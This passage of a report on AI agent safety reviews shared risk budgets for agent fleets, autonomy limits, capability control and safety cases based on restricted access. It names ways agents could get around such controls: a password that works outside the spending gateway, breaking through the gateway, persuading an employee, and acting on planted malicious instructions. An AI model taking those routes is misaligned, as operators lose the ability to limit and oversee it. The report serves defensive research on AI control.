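Each action has to be charged to the budget before the agent takes it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated a circuit breaker that shut down the fleet once losses reached the limit. When the circuit breaker received loss data late, the fleet's losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders.

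### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's main experiment simulates 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per day. Normally the agents buy at different times. Then a price alert briefly makes every agent about a hundred times as likely to buy.

With only local checks, every order was within its agent's limits, but the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. The local checks were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the company's limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The last figure mostly reflects the number of agents, since the company's limit stayed at $250,000 and five times as many agents lost about five times as much. A company could easily make the same mistake by adding agents and keeping the old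 rules for each one.

With the shared budget, no run exceeded the limit, and losses averaged 48% of the limit at every fleet size. The charge for an order was 52% of its value, so the $250,000 budget covered about $480,000 of orders. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it would lose about $120,000 on those orders.

The budget improved safety but could also block reasonable orders. All the routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders during it did, even though buying early might have been the right decision. Afterwards, routine orders had to wait until the budget refilled. One rogue project could also use up the shared account and block every other project. Giving each project its own limit raised the share of orders that an innocent project could place from 48% to 89%.

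The results also depend heavily on the charges. With charges at half their proper level, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without the software detecting it. With charges at four times the proper level, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend setting charges too high rather than too low, because people are more likely to notice blocked orders than hidden losses.

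Even correct prices can fail if losses are correlated. When the alert also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, an order lost 75% of its value on average, well above the 52% charge. The fleet exceeded the limit in 59% of runs even though the account appeared to be in order. Raising prices during the alert helped only if the software reacted almost immediately.

Agents seem to act alike when they see the same information. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks met the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% of them produced the same outside effect. This is good evidence for a shared account, and it casts doubt on prices that treat each agent's losses as independent.

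### Autonomy as the overlap of several budgets

An action can be cheap and low-risk but still take up a lot of someone's time. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, therefore limits an agent's autonomy to tasks that fit within three budgets: money and computing power, risk, and human attention. Suppose a coding task needs $20 of a $100 budget and 5 of 50 risk points, but three hours of review when the only reviewer has one hour free. The agent shouldn't do the task alone, because it exceeds the attention budget.

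Human attention appears to be a bottleneck. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 software developers in which autonomous agents increased the number of code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. According to the study, this is because people and organisations can't turn changes into finished software as fast as agents write them. Most of the budget schemes also fall back on human approval, so an agent that triggers too many requests could overwhelm the people checking it.

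Bhati suggests choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting weighted penalties for money spent, failures and attention used. No experiment has tested the proposal, and each organisation would have to choose its own weights.

### What a budget leaves the agent able to do

A budget can guarantee that total charges stay within a limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish this from a bound on actual losses, which also requires correct prices, accurate labels and a good model of how losses are correlated. Neither bounds capability, since an agent with a budget of zero may still know how to break into a bank. The budget also no longer restrains the agent if the agent finds a password that works outside the gateway.

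Budgets also miss harms from activity that they don't count as an action. Chen counts emails, payments and database changes against the budget, but not reasoning or generating text. An AI system could therefore give a user instructions for making a pathogen more lethal without using any of its budget. Reading doesn't use the budget either, although Chen's software counts reads separately for privacy reviews.

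A budget gives the operator a number that is exact, current and easy to act on, but it doesn't measure what the agent could do. That may be acceptable for an agent that acts mostly through tools. If a system's main danger is the information it provides, however, the number could stay at zero while the system causes serious harm.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, which aims to make a model follow human intentions and values. Appropriate behavior depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as, say, an educational exercise. Capability control would set hard limits that apply in every context, such as never giving detailed help with making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user offers.

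They define "capability" more broadly than this report does, to cover restrictions on what a system may do as well as what it can do. Developers can apply controls to the training data, to the model itself or to the system around it. Changes to the model often only suppress an ability, and further training or a clever prompt can bring it back. Filtering the data could actually remove the ability, but a model may still work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts.

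Budgets, like restrictions on tools, are controls around the system. Such controls can sometimes provide firm guarantees that don't depend on the model's training, and Siddiqui and colleagues consider them a primary line of defence for future agents. The controls fail if anyone can download the model and run it without them, so Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining all three approaches.

One objection is that a fully aligned model wouldn't need hard limits. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that limits are a backstop in case alignment fails. This seems right as long as nobody can verify that a model is fully aligned. Another objection is that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making an ability harder to extract still stops most realistic attackers.

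The objection that capability control reduces usefulness is harder to answer. Virology helps people make vaccines as well as pathogens. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. Tight budgets also reduce usefulness. At the lowest budget in Chen's refund table, losses fell by 96%, but activity fell by four-fifths. An operator under commercial pressure would be tempted to raise the budget until it no longer limited anything important.

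### Safety cases based on restricted access

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims made in safety cases. Some are about the model itself, for instance that it lacks certain knowledge. Others are about the controls around it, such as "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints."

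Showing that a research agent can't hack a company takes very different evidence from showing that it can't reach the company's network. For the first, the operator needs an upper bound on the agent's hacking ability, which the agent's failures on tests can't provide. For the second, the operator can inspect the connections and hire people to try to get out of the agent's environment. A budget can support a claim similar to the second, for example that the agent can't spend more than $1,000 a day because every payment goes through one gateway with a daily limit.

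The evidence has to come from the running system. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the models had internet access, so a safety case based on the intended settings, which ruled it out, would have been wrong. Lee and colleagues also warn that wider access to tools can invalidate earlier evidence. The operator would therefore have to redo part of the argument when the research agent gets web access on Wednesday. Yet at most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connect safety claims to monitoring during operation.

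An operator who restricts an agent's access still has to assume that the agent can't break through the gateway, steal a password or persuade an employee to act for it. This is a much narrower assumption than a limit on the agent's general capability, and people can test it directly against the controls in place. But it becomes harder to defend as models get better at hacking and persuasion, so an operator who relies on budgets has to keep measuring those abilities.
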